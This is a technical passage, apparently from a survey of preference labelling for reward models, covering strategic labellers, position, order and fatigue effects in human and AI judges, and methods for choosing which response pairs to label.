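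That condition is hard to meet for a company with thousands of labellers who each judge a few dozen pairs. The method also assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently, for example by making an answer more concise without making it less complete, which is often impossible in real text.

### When exaggeration stops paying

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for ordinary pooled training. The result assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the training pairs resemble the choices the model will later face. Under these assumptions, a model trained on pooled labels benefits or harms each person exactly as much, on average, as a lottery that picks a labeller at random for each question and follows that labeller's choice.

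A labeller can gain influence by exaggerating a preference. Suppose a labeller's utility for one of two responses is higher by 1.1, so they honestly pick it 75 percent of the time. If they are one of ten equally weighted labellers and pick it every time instead, they raise the chance that the lottery selects it by 2.5 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that with noisy labels like these, exaggerating always benefits the labeller.

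The incentive to exaggerate shrinks as honest labellers become more decisive. With a utility difference of 4.4, an honest labeller already picks the better response 98.8 percent of the time, so exaggeration adds almost nothing. In the deterministic limit, where honest labellers always pick the response they prefer, they have no room to exaggerate, and picking the other response only hurts them. Ordinary pooled training is therefore strategyproof in this limit.

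The limit has a drawback, because votes don't record how strongly people feel. If nine labellers mildly prefer a response and the tenth finds it seriously harmful, the lottery still selects it nine times in ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when every labeller has a fixed weight, such a lottery can yield an arbitrarily small share of the best possible average utility. The loss was limited in the four sets of real choices they examined, one of which came from 2,387 people comparing chatbot responses.

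The result also depends on conditions that adaptive selection can break. A program that concentrates on uncertain pairs no longer trains on the kind of choices the model will face. And if a labeller's answers affect which pairs they get, they may gain influence with the same trick as the buyer who refuses the bag at 10 euros. For example, a labeller who cares about poetry could give contradictory answers about it, so that the program's estimates stay uncertain and it sends them more poems to judge.

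Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a method is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person their favourite outcome from a menu that depends only on other people's reports. Prince follows the same idea by sealing the envelope before the first question. A company could apply part of it by choosing each labeller's pairs at random or based on other people's labels. The labeller could still exaggerate, but false answers would no longer bring them more of the pairs they care about.

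### Proven incentives and observed manipulation

These proofs show that a self-interested labeller could gain by answering strategically, but not that labellers do so. For tests, there is direct evidence of strategic behaviour from live trials in which test takers failed on purpose and from the memorized GRE questions. There seems to be no published case of paid labellers deliberately steering a commercial language model through their preference labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues worked from theory, and Wojtowicz and colleagues assumed the choices in their data were honest.

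One paid labeller among many has little to gain from answering strategically. With 1,000 equally weighted labellers, the one in the example above could shift the model by only 0.025 percentage points. A hundred acting together could shift it by 2.5 points, so an organised group is a more plausible threat, as is anyone whose labels carry unusual weight, such as one of only two experts on a medical topic. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of honesty, because a company may not look for manipulation or publish what it finds, and a false label looks the same as an honest one from someone with unusual tastes.

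Payment may help with labellers who are careless or want to earn more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points to peer prediction, which uses payment rules that compare people's answers with one another when no correct answer is available. The simplest version pays two labellers when they agree. This encourages each to give the answer they expect from the other, which could favour an obvious shortcut such as picking the longer response. Better rules are designed to correct for this, but a small bonus won't deter someone who wants to influence what millions of people read.

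A company could test for steering by randomly dividing its labellers into two groups and giving both the same pairs. It would truthfully tell one group that their labels will train the next model and the other that theirs will not. If the groups' labels differ mainly on politically sensitive pairs, some people in the first group are probably trying to steer the model. If the first group is instead more consistent on every topic, knowing that the labels matter has probably made people more careful.

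## Position, order and fatigue

Even honest and careful people can answer the same question differently depending on how a program presents it. A labeller comparing two condolence letters may favour the left-hand one because they read it first. They may also be tired if the pair comes near the end of a long session, or have just read five clumsy letters that make both of these look good. The order of the options, the question's place in the session and the question before it can each change an answer, and each needs a different remedy.

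### Measuring a preference for one side

A labeller's general mood cancels out of a comparison, but a preference for one side does not. In the Bradley–Terry model it takes one extra number, $\beta$, the advantage of coming first. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the utilities of the first and second options, then

$$P(\text{first chosen}) = \sigma(v_1 - v_2 + \beta)$$

A negative $\beta$ favours the second option.

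Suppose 100 labellers see letter A first and 80 of them choose it. A may be much better, or the labellers may tend to choose whatever they read first. To find out, the researcher shows letter B first to another 100 labellers, and 50 of them choose A. Write $d$ for A's advantage in utility. The odds of choosing A are 4 to 1 in one order and even in the other, so

$$d + \beta = \log 4 = 1.39, \qquad d - \beta = \log 1 = 0$$

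Both $d$ and $\beta$ are therefore 0.69. Coming first doubles a letter's odds, and without that advantage 67 percent of labellers would choose A.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) works out when a researcher can separate the effect of position from the effect of quality without showing any pair in both orders. Suppose labellers compare response A with B, B with C and C with A, and always see the first-named response first. The three differences in utility add up to zero, so the three log-odds of choosing the first response add up to $3\beta$, which gives the position effect $\beta$. But if a company always puts its new models' responses first and its old models' second, better new responses and a preference for the first position produce the same data, however many labels the company collects.

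### Items that get harder later in a test

An adaptive test usually treats an item's difficulty as fixed, although people may tire or run short of time as they go on. The ASVAB calibrates new items near the start of a subtest but may later use them near the end.

Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 1.0 early in a test, but fatigue raises its difficulty to 1.3 later on. A person with an ability of 1.0 would pass it 50 percent of the time early in the test and 39 percent of the time later. The program still uses a difficulty of 1.0, so it counts some of the effect of fatigue as low ability. If every item shifted by the same amount, the maximum-likelihood estimate would be 0.3 too low. The item would give only about 5 percent less information than the program calculates, so in this example fatigue does more harm by biasing scores than by worsening the choice of questions.

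A fixed test can give everyone the items in the same order, so the effect of an item's position is similar for everyone, but an adaptive test may give the same item third to one person and fifteenth to another.

Researchers can check for position effects by fitting a series of IRT models to the calibration data, starting with simple effects and adding more complicated ones. In data from three adaptive tests, with 1,632 people in all, the effects found this way differed from test to test, so a testing organisation can't safely apply one test's correction to another. Including position effects in the model kept researchers from overestimating how much abilities varied and how reliable the tests were.

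*Investigating Approaches to Controlling Item Position Effects in Computerized Adaptive Tests* (2024) used a simulation to compare ways of handling position effects. Designing the pretest or the item pool to account for position gave more accurate ability estimates than adjusting individual items or doing nothing. Position effects in real tests may differ from the simulated ones. A better pretest can also require more data, since calibrating every item separately at three positions would take three times as many answers.

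### Order in choice surveys

People answering choice surveys tend to pick the first or last option more often than the others, according to Kessels and Mee (2024). They warn that this can appear as a difference in taste in hierarchical Bayes estimates. Suppose two laptop buyers have identical preferences and both pick the left-hand laptop when they are unsure. If Dell appears on the left more often in one buyer's questionnaire, that buyer will seem to like Dell more. Kessels and Mee recommend balancing the positions in the design and adding a term for order, like $\beta$ above, to the analysis.

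In 1994 Chrzan reported that the order of the questions changed the estimated partworths, but by too little to matter in practice and in no predictable pattern. The order of features within each product description also affected the partworths in choice-based conjoint.

Day, Bateman and colleagues (2012), in *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies*, used a large survey about improving tap water to test separately for effects of a question's position and of the questions before it. They found robust evidence of order effects. Showing people the questions in advance changed the pattern of the effects on preferences but did not remove them, so surprise at later questions can't be the whole explanation.

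*Distal order effects in stated preference surveys* found that the order of earlier attitude questions in an online survey on climate policy could substantially change how much people were willing to pay. ACA asks people to rate features before it shows them pairs, so the ratings may similarly influence how they answer the pairs.

Longer surveys give people practice but also bore them. Johnson and Orme report that people typically take 12 to 15 seconds per CBC question once they have warmed up. Hoogerbrugge and van der Wagt found that predictions stop improving after about ten questions, close to the 12 in the laptop study. However, Bansak and colleagues asked people up to 30 conjoint questions and found only a limited decline in answer quality.

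These findings can both be true because someone who has settled on a rule can apply it consistently for 30 questions without telling the researcher anything new after the tenth. Li and colleagues argued in 2022 that people adapt to repeated questions by developing ways of choosing that suit the survey and may differ from how they choose elsewhere. If so, consistent answers late in a survey are weak evidence that it still measures what people would buy.

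### Order effects when the questions adapt

In a fixed survey, the researcher can shuffle the questions and see whether people answer the same question differently at different points. This is harder in an adaptive program, because a question's place in the session is related to its content.

Suppose a program moves from easy pairs to close ones, and a labeller's agreement with its predictions falls from 85 to 65 percent. Fatigue may explain the fall, but the model predicts the same fall for a fully alert labeller if the typical difference in utility within a pair shrinks from 1.7 to 0.6.

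The effect of the preceding question is similarly hard to separate from the buyer's preferences. A buyer who accepts a lighter laptop for 400 dollars extra may next see the same offer at 600 dollars, and may refuse partly because 600 looks expensive after 400. The program then estimates that the lower weight is worth less than 600 dollars to that buyer. Because it asks about 600 dollars only after a buyer accepts 400, the data contain no answers to that question from people who had just seen a higher price.

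Position effects can also be confused with differences in quality. If a program always puts the response with the higher predicted score on the left, a preference for the left will seem to confirm its predictions. The likelihood argument for ignoring adaptive selection holds here only if the model includes the effect of left-right order.

A company can avoid most of these problems by randomizing which side each option appears on and spreading randomly chosen pairs throughout each session. If agreement falls on the random pairs as well as the adaptive ones, fatigue is a likely cause. If it falls only on the adaptive pairs, those pairs have probably become harder.

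### Side preferences in people

Several datasets can be used to check how often people choose the option in each position. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) contains judgements of chatbot responses, usually from three to five paid labellers per pair. *SocialArena* (2026) collected votes on short role-playing responses and required a reason for each vote. In *PRISM-X* (2026), about 500 people talked to four language models side by side and ranked them. *Copilot Arena* (2025) showed programmers two suggested pieces of code, one above the other.

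| People | Options | Preferred the first | Preferred the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* labellers | 2 | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| *SocialArena* voters | 2 | 39.2% | 43.6% |
| *PRISM-X* participants | 4 | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| *Copilot Arena* programmers | 2 | 86% | 14% |

Outside Copilot Arena, people leaned slightly towards the last option. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which could explain part of its gap. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), with 40,476 pairs, also has a slight imbalance that could come from either position or response quality. The *PRISM-X* result is better evidence because the researchers randomized the positions. *PARIKSHA* (2024) repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the options swapped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90 percent of the time on average.

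Copilot Arena also randomized the order, so better code in the top position can't explain the 86 percent. Programmers accepted the top suggestion with Tab and the lower one with Shift+Tab. They took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top suggestion and 9 seconds to choose the lower one, which the researchers take as a sign that pressing Tab was not automatic. But six seconds is long enough to read the first suggestion and accept it without looking at the second. Unlike paid labellers, who had to compare the responses, these users wanted to get on with their work.

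In 2009 the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange stopped listing equally rated answers by age and began listing them in random order, which created a natural experiment on the effect of position. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that an older answer was up to 30 percent more likely to be chosen when it came first than when the order was random. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page, which is a reason to show labellers only a few responses at a time.

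### Tired labellers and the previous text

There is less evidence on fatigue in preference labelling, so most of the evidence here comes from related work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labelled the sentiment of texts. On average, they gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row in the first batch, and 1.7 to 1.9 times in the sixth and seventh. The increase was clearest for two of them, in the same batches where agreement fell most steeply. They may have stopped thinking about each text, although a batch with more similar texts would also produce longer runs.

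Labellers' standards can also change from one day to the next. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked passages from research papers as annoying or not. One marked 5.6 percent of the passages from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so tiredness during a session is an unlikely cause. Because the passages came in random order, the change affected all groups of papers alike and distorted the overall rates more than the comparisons between groups.

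Ratings can also depend on the texts that came before. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they tended to give a text a lower subjectivity score after several highly subjective ones. In an experiment in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), the number of tweets people labeled as hate speech or as offensive language also changed with which of the two questions about a tweet came first.

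If a labeller becomes harsher, a direct comparison cancels out the change because the harsher standard applies to both answers. It doesn't cancel out a change in the labeller's priorities, for example if reading five long-winded answers in a row makes them value brevity more. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes checking preference labels for changes in the labeller's state as they work.

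### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that gives preference labels or evaluations in place of a person. It doesn't get tired, but it can favor one position much more strongly than people do. *PRISM-X* also had GPT-4o imitate the participants, hold its own conversations and rank the four models. It ranked the model in first position best 44.9 percent of the time and the model in last position 7.2 percent of the time. When GPT-4o instead judged the real participants' conversations, the figures were 33.8 and 15.0 percent.

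In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four AI judges to compare summaries of 200 news articles. They kept the summaries to about the same length and showed every pair in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order changed the verdict on 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt.

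A flip does not prove that a judge prefers one side. People also change their minds when they see a pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68 percent of the time. The direction of the flips is more informative. If the two verdicts are independent, the side-preference model gives

$$\frac{P(\text{first place chosen both times})}{P(\text{second place chosen both times})} = e^{2\beta}$$

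for any difference in quality. In the example with the letters, these probabilities would be 40 and 10 percent. Ordinary inconsistency would make them equal.

When the article came before the summaries, one of the judges, DeepSeek-V3.1, chose the first summary both times on 52 percent of pairs and the second both times on 1 percent. When the article came after the summaries, it chose the first both times on 7 percent and the second both times on 26 percent. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A correction for position bias estimated with one prompt can therefore increase the bias with another.

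The favoured position also varies between studies. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), the average verdict favoured the first response in every language and on every criterion. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three judges favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60 percent of the time. Position bias can distort tests of the judges. When *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) moved the response that people preferred from first to second place, its judges' agreement with people rose from 63.0 to 69.3 percent.

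Larger models sometimes show less position bias. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 chose the same position in both orders on 18 percent of pairs, and the smallest did so on 56 percent. All the judges named here are older or smaller than the best models of late 2026, so a company should measure its own judge's bias instead of relying on these figures.

Order affects choices most when the two responses are close in quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4's side preference was more noticeable when the two models performed similarly and could almost disappear when one was much better. The model predicts this even if $\beta$ stays the same. With $\beta = 0.69$, swapping two equally good responses changes the chance of choosing one of them from 67 to 33 percent. If that response is better by 4 units, the chance changes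 only from 99 to 96 percent. A program that picks pairs because they look close therefore picks those most affected by order.

Scoring one response at a time doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges a list describing each possible score and varied its order. On one set of summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last description 31 percent of the time and the first 12 percent of the time. Without position bias, each figure would have been 20 percent. Reordering the list changed which response scored highest on 15 to 41 percent of prompts. Averaging scores over several random orders brought some judges closer to human ratings, and three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten did.

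### What each remedy costs

Choosing the sides at random costs almost nothing and stops any response from gaining a systematic advantage. But the side preference still adds noise to each label. Let $P$ be the chance of choosing the first of two equally good responses, and let $D = 2P - 1$, the chance of choosing the first minus the chance of choosing the second. Compared with a labeller who has no side preference, the fraction of information left in each label is

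$$\frac{P(1-P)}{0.25} = 1 - D^2$$

If the two responses in each pair are close in quality and the whole imbalance in *HelpSteer2-Preference* comes from the labellers, less than 1 percent of the information in their choices is lost. For the Copilot Arena programmers, the loss would be about half, so Copilot Arena would need roughly twice as many votes to collect the same amount of information.

Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgements. This may be affordable with an AI judge, but with human judges the same money could pay for labels on twice as many pairs. People may also remember their first answer unless some time passes or someone else judges the swapped pair. A cheaper check is to swap a random tenth of the pairs, as *PARIKSHA* did.

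Averaging the two orders doesn't fully correct the estimates either. With the letters, the average of 80 and 50 percent is 65 percent, slightly below the 67 percent that labellers without a side preference would give. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes a judge look less sensitive to quality than it is, with its sensitivity again multiplied by about $1 - D^2$ for close pairs. A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90 percent of the time appears only 36 percent as sensitive as it is. A company that drops judges who appear insensitive might therefore drop one whose side preference it could have corrected.

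Modelling the position preference avoids this and needs no extra labels if responses were randomly assigned to sides. For a reward model, the company adds the labeller's $\beta$ to the difference between the two scores during training and leaves it out when scoring new responses. Liu and colleagues found that allowing for position reduced log loss on new verdicts by 14 to 23 percent across four datasets. In one, it moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place, matching the ranking from human votes.

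To estimate $\beta$, the company needs to record which response came first and collect enough labels. With $n$ labels on close pairs, the standard error is about $2/\sqrt{n}$. Fifty labels from one person give a standard error of 0.28, more than twice the size of the $\beta$ of −0.13 that corresponds to the imbalance in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. To estimate $\beta$ for each person, the company would therefore have to share information across labellers, for example with hierarchical Bayes. An AI judge can provide thousands of labels, but modelling can't recover much from a judge that nearly always picks the same side. In the data that Liu and colleagues analysed, one judge chose the first response in more than 99 percent of its verdicts on swapped pairs.

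Some researchers discard the affected labels instead. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) keeps only the Copilot Arena votes for the second suggestion, since people who chose the first may never have looked at the other. If 86 percent of votes go to the first suggestion, this filter discards all of them. It also leaves the preferred suggestion second in every pair, so an AI judge that always picked the second would get a perfect score unless the researchers reshuffled the pairs. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, advises recording position and modelling it instead of removing the items. In 27 sets of verdicts from older models, position decided between 8 and 84 percent of the items, with a median of 40 percent, so discarding those items could remove a large part of the data.

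Allowing ties lets a judge avoid picking a side when the responses seem equally good. When Zarei and colleagues added this option to a simple request for the better summary, total disagreement between the two orders increased in six of eight settings, because judges often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Ties worked better when the judges first wrote an analysis of both summaries. The table shows results for two judges that compared the summaries on four separate criteria, with the article placed after the summaries.

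| Method | GPT-4o-mini: orders disagree | GPT-4o-mini: same winner | GPT-OSS-120b: orders disagree | GPT-OSS-120b: same winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties, no analysis | 82% | 18% | 34% | 66% |
| Ties only | 61% | 20% | 22% | 22% |
| Analysis only | 63% | 37% | 39% | 61% |
| Ties and analysis | 36% | 9% | 12% | 24% |

In the remaining cases, the judge declared a tie in both orders. Using ties and analysis together reduced disagreement the most but left few clear winners. With GPT-4o-mini, 1,000 comparisons, each judged in both orders, would give about 90 clear winners. Zarei and colleagues collected no human labels, so nobody knows how many of the ties were correct.

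A tie contains information, and a company can count it as half a win for each response, as Liu and colleagues do. But ties also give human labellers an easy way to avoid a decision. *HelpSteer2-Preference* left out the tie option so that labellers would look more closely at small differences. The company could allow ties for a random half of its labellers and check whether that half spends less time on each pair and declares ties even when the other half clearly agrees on a winner.

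## Choosing which pairs of model responses to label

Many programs that choose pairs for labelling tend to pick responses that look about equally good, even though the labels for these pairs are the most affected by which response is shown on the left. The number of labels these programs save varies between studies, and in some studies random pairs work just as well.

### The labelling loop

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses a typical loop. The pool holds 40,000 prompts with ten responses each. In every round, the program draws 500 prompts at random. Each prompt's ten responses make 45 pairs, so there are 22,500 pairs to choose from. A reward model trained on existing labels predicts which response a labeller would prefer in each pair, and a selection rule picks a batch of 125 to 1,000 pairs. Once the batch is labelled, the program retrains the reward model on all the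 labels collected so far and starts the next round.

An adaptive test can update its estimate after every answer. But a labelling company may have hundreds of people working at once and can't make them wait for retraining, so the program chooses a whole batch of pairs using slightly outdated estimates. Shen and colleagues found that their best rules for choosing pairs did better with small batches and frequent retraining.

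Many rules also require an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, but an ordinary reward model outputs only a score. One solution is an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same labels from different random starting points. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses 100 small networks that all take one language model's internal representation of the text as input. If the networks disagree about a pair, the labels collected so far don't determine which response is preferred. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating this uncertainty and examines how the model's design affects their quality.

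### What the information matrix measures

The uncertainty can also come from Fisher information, as in adaptive tests. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, $r(x, y) = w^\top \phi(x, y)$. In a neural network, Shen and colleagues take $\phi$ to be the numbers in the last layer before the score. Write $z$ for the features of the first response minus those of the second, so that the chance of preferring the first is $p = \sigma(w^\top z)$. The information in a set of labelled pairs is then a matrix:

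$$I = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\, z_k z_k^\top$$

The formula $a^2P(1-P)$ from testing is the one-dimensional case, with $z$ in place of the discrimination $a$. A label is most informative when the two responses differ a lot but are about equally likely to be preferred, for example when one is much more thorough and the other much clearer. Two identical responses are also equally likely to be preferred, but labeling them provides no information because $z$ is zero.

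The inverse of $I$ approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. For any pair, the predicted difference in score is $m = w^\top z$, and its standard error is $s = \sqrt{z^\top I^{-1} z}$. Selection rules differ mainly in how they use $m$ and $s$.

Uncertainty sampling picks the pair whose predicted odds are closest to even, so it depends only on $m$. G-optimal selection aims to reduce the largest $s$ among the candidate pairs, and a simple version labels the pair with the largest current $s$. D-optimal selection maximizes the determinant of $I$, which shrinks the ellipsoid of plausible weights. One more label multiplies the determinant by $1 + s^2p(1-p)$, so balance and uncertainty trade off at the same rate that Sauré and Vielma found for conjoint questions.

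Zhao and Jun argue that uncertainty about a pair matters only if it leaves the preferred response in doubt. Their rule measures how far a confidence interval around $m$ would have to shrink to exclude zero. If the interval extends two standard errors on each side, that distance is $2s - |m|$. The four rules can each choose a different pair from the same small pool.

| Pair | Predicted difference | Standard error | Interval | Increase in determinant | Rule that picks it |
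|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.25 | 0.5 to 5.5 | 7% | G-optimal |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.00 | −0.5 to 3.5 | 15% | D-optimal |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.60 | −0.8 to 1.6 | 9% | Zhao and Jun |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6% | Uncertainty sampling |

The program's estimate is least certain for pair 1, but it already shows which response people prefer. For pair 4, the estimate is certain enough to show that the two responses are almost tied.

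Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can need far fewer labels than G-optimal selection. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, and the score difference in one is a tenth as large as in the others. Ignoring constants and logarithms, G-optimal selection needs 10,000 labels because it labels all the pairs about equally often until it has settled the hardest one. Their rule needs about 200 because it stops labelling each easy pair once that pair's interval excludes zero.

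The highest-ranked pairs may be near copies of one another, which complicates choosing a whole batch. Suppose two almost identical pairs each have even odds and $s^2 = 4$. Labelling one doubles the determinant but also reduces $s^2$ for the other to 2, so the second label multiplies the determinant by only 1.5. An unrelated pair with $s^2 = 3$ would multiply it by 1.75. D-optimal selection accounts for the overlap when it scores the batch as a whole, but uncertainty sampling scores each pair separately and would pick both copies.

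### Why close pairs can disappoint

For the same difference in features, a pair whose two responses are equally likely to be picked gives about five times as much information as a pair where labellers pick one response 95 percent of the time. But it takes many labels to learn which response in a close pair is better. If one response is better by 0.1 in log-odds, labellers pick it 52.5 percent of the time, and a company would need 1,600 labels on that pair alone to estimate the difference with a standard error of half its size.

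Both calculations are right, because they measure different things. We learn little about this pair from its label, but a small change in the weights would shift the pair's odds noticeably, so combining many such labels gives a precise estimate of the weights. If the odds were 95 percent, the same change would barely move them. The gain therefore depends on the reward model using the same weights for thousands of pairs, and on labellers' mistakes following the logistic curve.

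Labellers may depart from that curve by guessing. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a labeller who pays attention with probability $\theta$ and otherwise answers at random. The chance of choosing the first response becomes $P = \theta\sigma(m) + (1-\theta)/2$, and for a fixed difference in features the information is proportional to

$$\frac{\theta^2\,[\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))]^2}{P(1-P)}$$

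If labellers are attentive 90 percent of the time on every pair, a tied pair gives 0.20 units of information and a pair with a difference of 2 gives 0.07, so close pairs are still more informative. But two long answers of similar quality are tedious to compare, and people may guess more often on them. If attention falls to 30 percent on tied pairs and stays at 90 percent on the clearer ones, a tied pair gives only 0.02 units, about a third as much as a clear one.

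Two small studies suggest that labels on close pairs are less reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, "slightly better" verdicts were so inconsistent across repeat judgements that the researchers tested models only on pairs judged "much better". In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs, and in 63 percent of their disagreements one person called the pair a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they usually picked the same one.

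A pair can also look close because labellers missed something. Suppose one of two medical answers is slightly better written but gives a dangerous dose in its last paragraph. If half the labellers stop reading early, the votes may split evenly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry model treats this as a small difference in quality, although the real difference is large. A program that favours pairs with even predicted odds would then collect more labels on similar pairs from the same people, when it should send one of those pairs to a doctor.

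An ensemble can at least avoid pairs in which neither response is better. Asghari and colleagues choose the pair for which the predicted probabilities vary most across their 100 networks. If every network predicts 50 percent, the variance is zero. If half predict 20 percent and half predict 80 percent, the average is still 50 percent but the standard deviation is 30 points, and a label would show which half is closer to the truth. Uncertainty sampling can't distinguish these two cases. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

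### Tests against random selection

Zhao and Jun tested their rule on existing human judgements from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. They hid the labels, then revealed 50 at a time for the pairs each selection method chose, and repeated the experiment 50 times with different splits of the data. The reward model was a set of weights on fixed features from Gemma 2, a small Google language model. They compared the rule with random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal selection, APO, which picks the pair with the widest interval, and "selective sampling", which goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first one still in doubt.

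Zhao and Jun's rule predicted held-out human choices more accurately than all five. D-optimal selection did well early and then stopped improving, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun explain the plateau by saying that D-optimal selection doesn't use the labels, but the labels do affect the predicted probabilities in their formula for it. They also had the trained reward models pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models graded the picks. Their rule again did best on average, but some of the confidence intervals included zero. They report learning curves but don't say how many labels the rule saves.

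The theoretical guarantee applies to a more elaborate version of the method, which collects a second set of labels on all the pairs it has chosen. The proof requires that the answers used in the final estimate did not influence which pairs were chosen, so the company pays for two labels per pair. In a simulation, Zhao and Jun used a practical version that keeps the original labels. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than any other method in that simulation because it kept choosing hard pairs that all differed in the same way, so the labels provided little information about other differences.

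Shen and colleagues compared eight methods for choosing pairs of responses from three language models, using labels from existing reward models instead of people. D-optimal selection and a version that also counts the information in earlier labels did best and varied least across five runs. All the methods learned faster when they could compare responses to different prompts, and uncertainty sampling improved the most. This benefit may not carry over to human labellers, who may find it harder than a reward model does to compare a poem with an answer about taxes.

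Other studies do report savings. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) needed 33 to 68 percent fewer labels on datasets of human preferences. Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of an older method that used 200,000. But the older method collected every label on responses from the original model and trained only once, while the new method retrained after every 64 labels, so its responses kept improving. Retraining that often with random pairs also did much better than the older method, so the tenfold saving comes from both frequent retraining and better pairs. The paper's thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation.

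The labels in that study came from a larger reward model trained on real human feedback. The study converted this model's scores into choices with the Bradley–Terry formula and also used the model to grade the final results. Simulated labellers that follow the formula exactly give an advantage to methods that assume it, just as Benton's simulated students made adaptive exams look better than real students did.

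### Large gaps instead of close pairs

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about close pairs. They collected responses to each prompt from 30 language models and had an AI judge score the chosen responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. They used the labels to train an 8-billion-parameter model with Direct Preference Optimization and to train a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model for six of their nine selection methods, on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

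| How the method chose each pair | Responses judged per prompt | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that are probably the best | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst after judging all of them | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Always the same large and small model | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

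Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, the most uncertain pairs were clearly worse than random pairs for training the language model and no better for the reward model. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 labeled large-gap pairs produced a better language model than training on 60,000 labeled random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 labels to match the performance of those trained on the full original dataset.

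Direct training probably explains part of this pattern. It makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, so if both are excellent, the language model also learns to avoid an excellent answer. The method in the last row of the table used no judgements and just assumed that a 32-billion-parameter model writes better answers than a 0.6-billion-parameter one. It produced the best language model, which suggests that contrast can matter more than labels. It also produced by far the worst reward model, which was trained on only one kind of contrast.

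*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage for large gaps. It tested a method based on *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024). The method first chooses the prompts where the language model's own answers vary most, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the labels came from reward models and from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The selected pairs did not consistently improve on random ones, and they did worse in one comparison with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Each cycle of choosing pairs and retraining also took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

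Selecting pairs did help in one unstable case. When Oh and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma model to avoid harmful answers, some runs with random pairs badly damaged its general abilities. With one judge, training on random pairs lowered its average benchmark score by 9.6 points, while training on selected pairs left the score unchanged.

The two studies may disagree because their pools differ. Melikidze and colleagues had responses from 30 models of very different ability, so the selection method could find large gaps that a random pair would usually miss. Oh and colleagues drew all the responses from the one model they were training, which may have left few large gaps to find. Neither study varied the pool while keeping everything else the same. There is similar doubt about selection in translation. In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*,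 Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) found that neither the informativeness nor the diversity of the chosen examples was correlated with how well a model performed.

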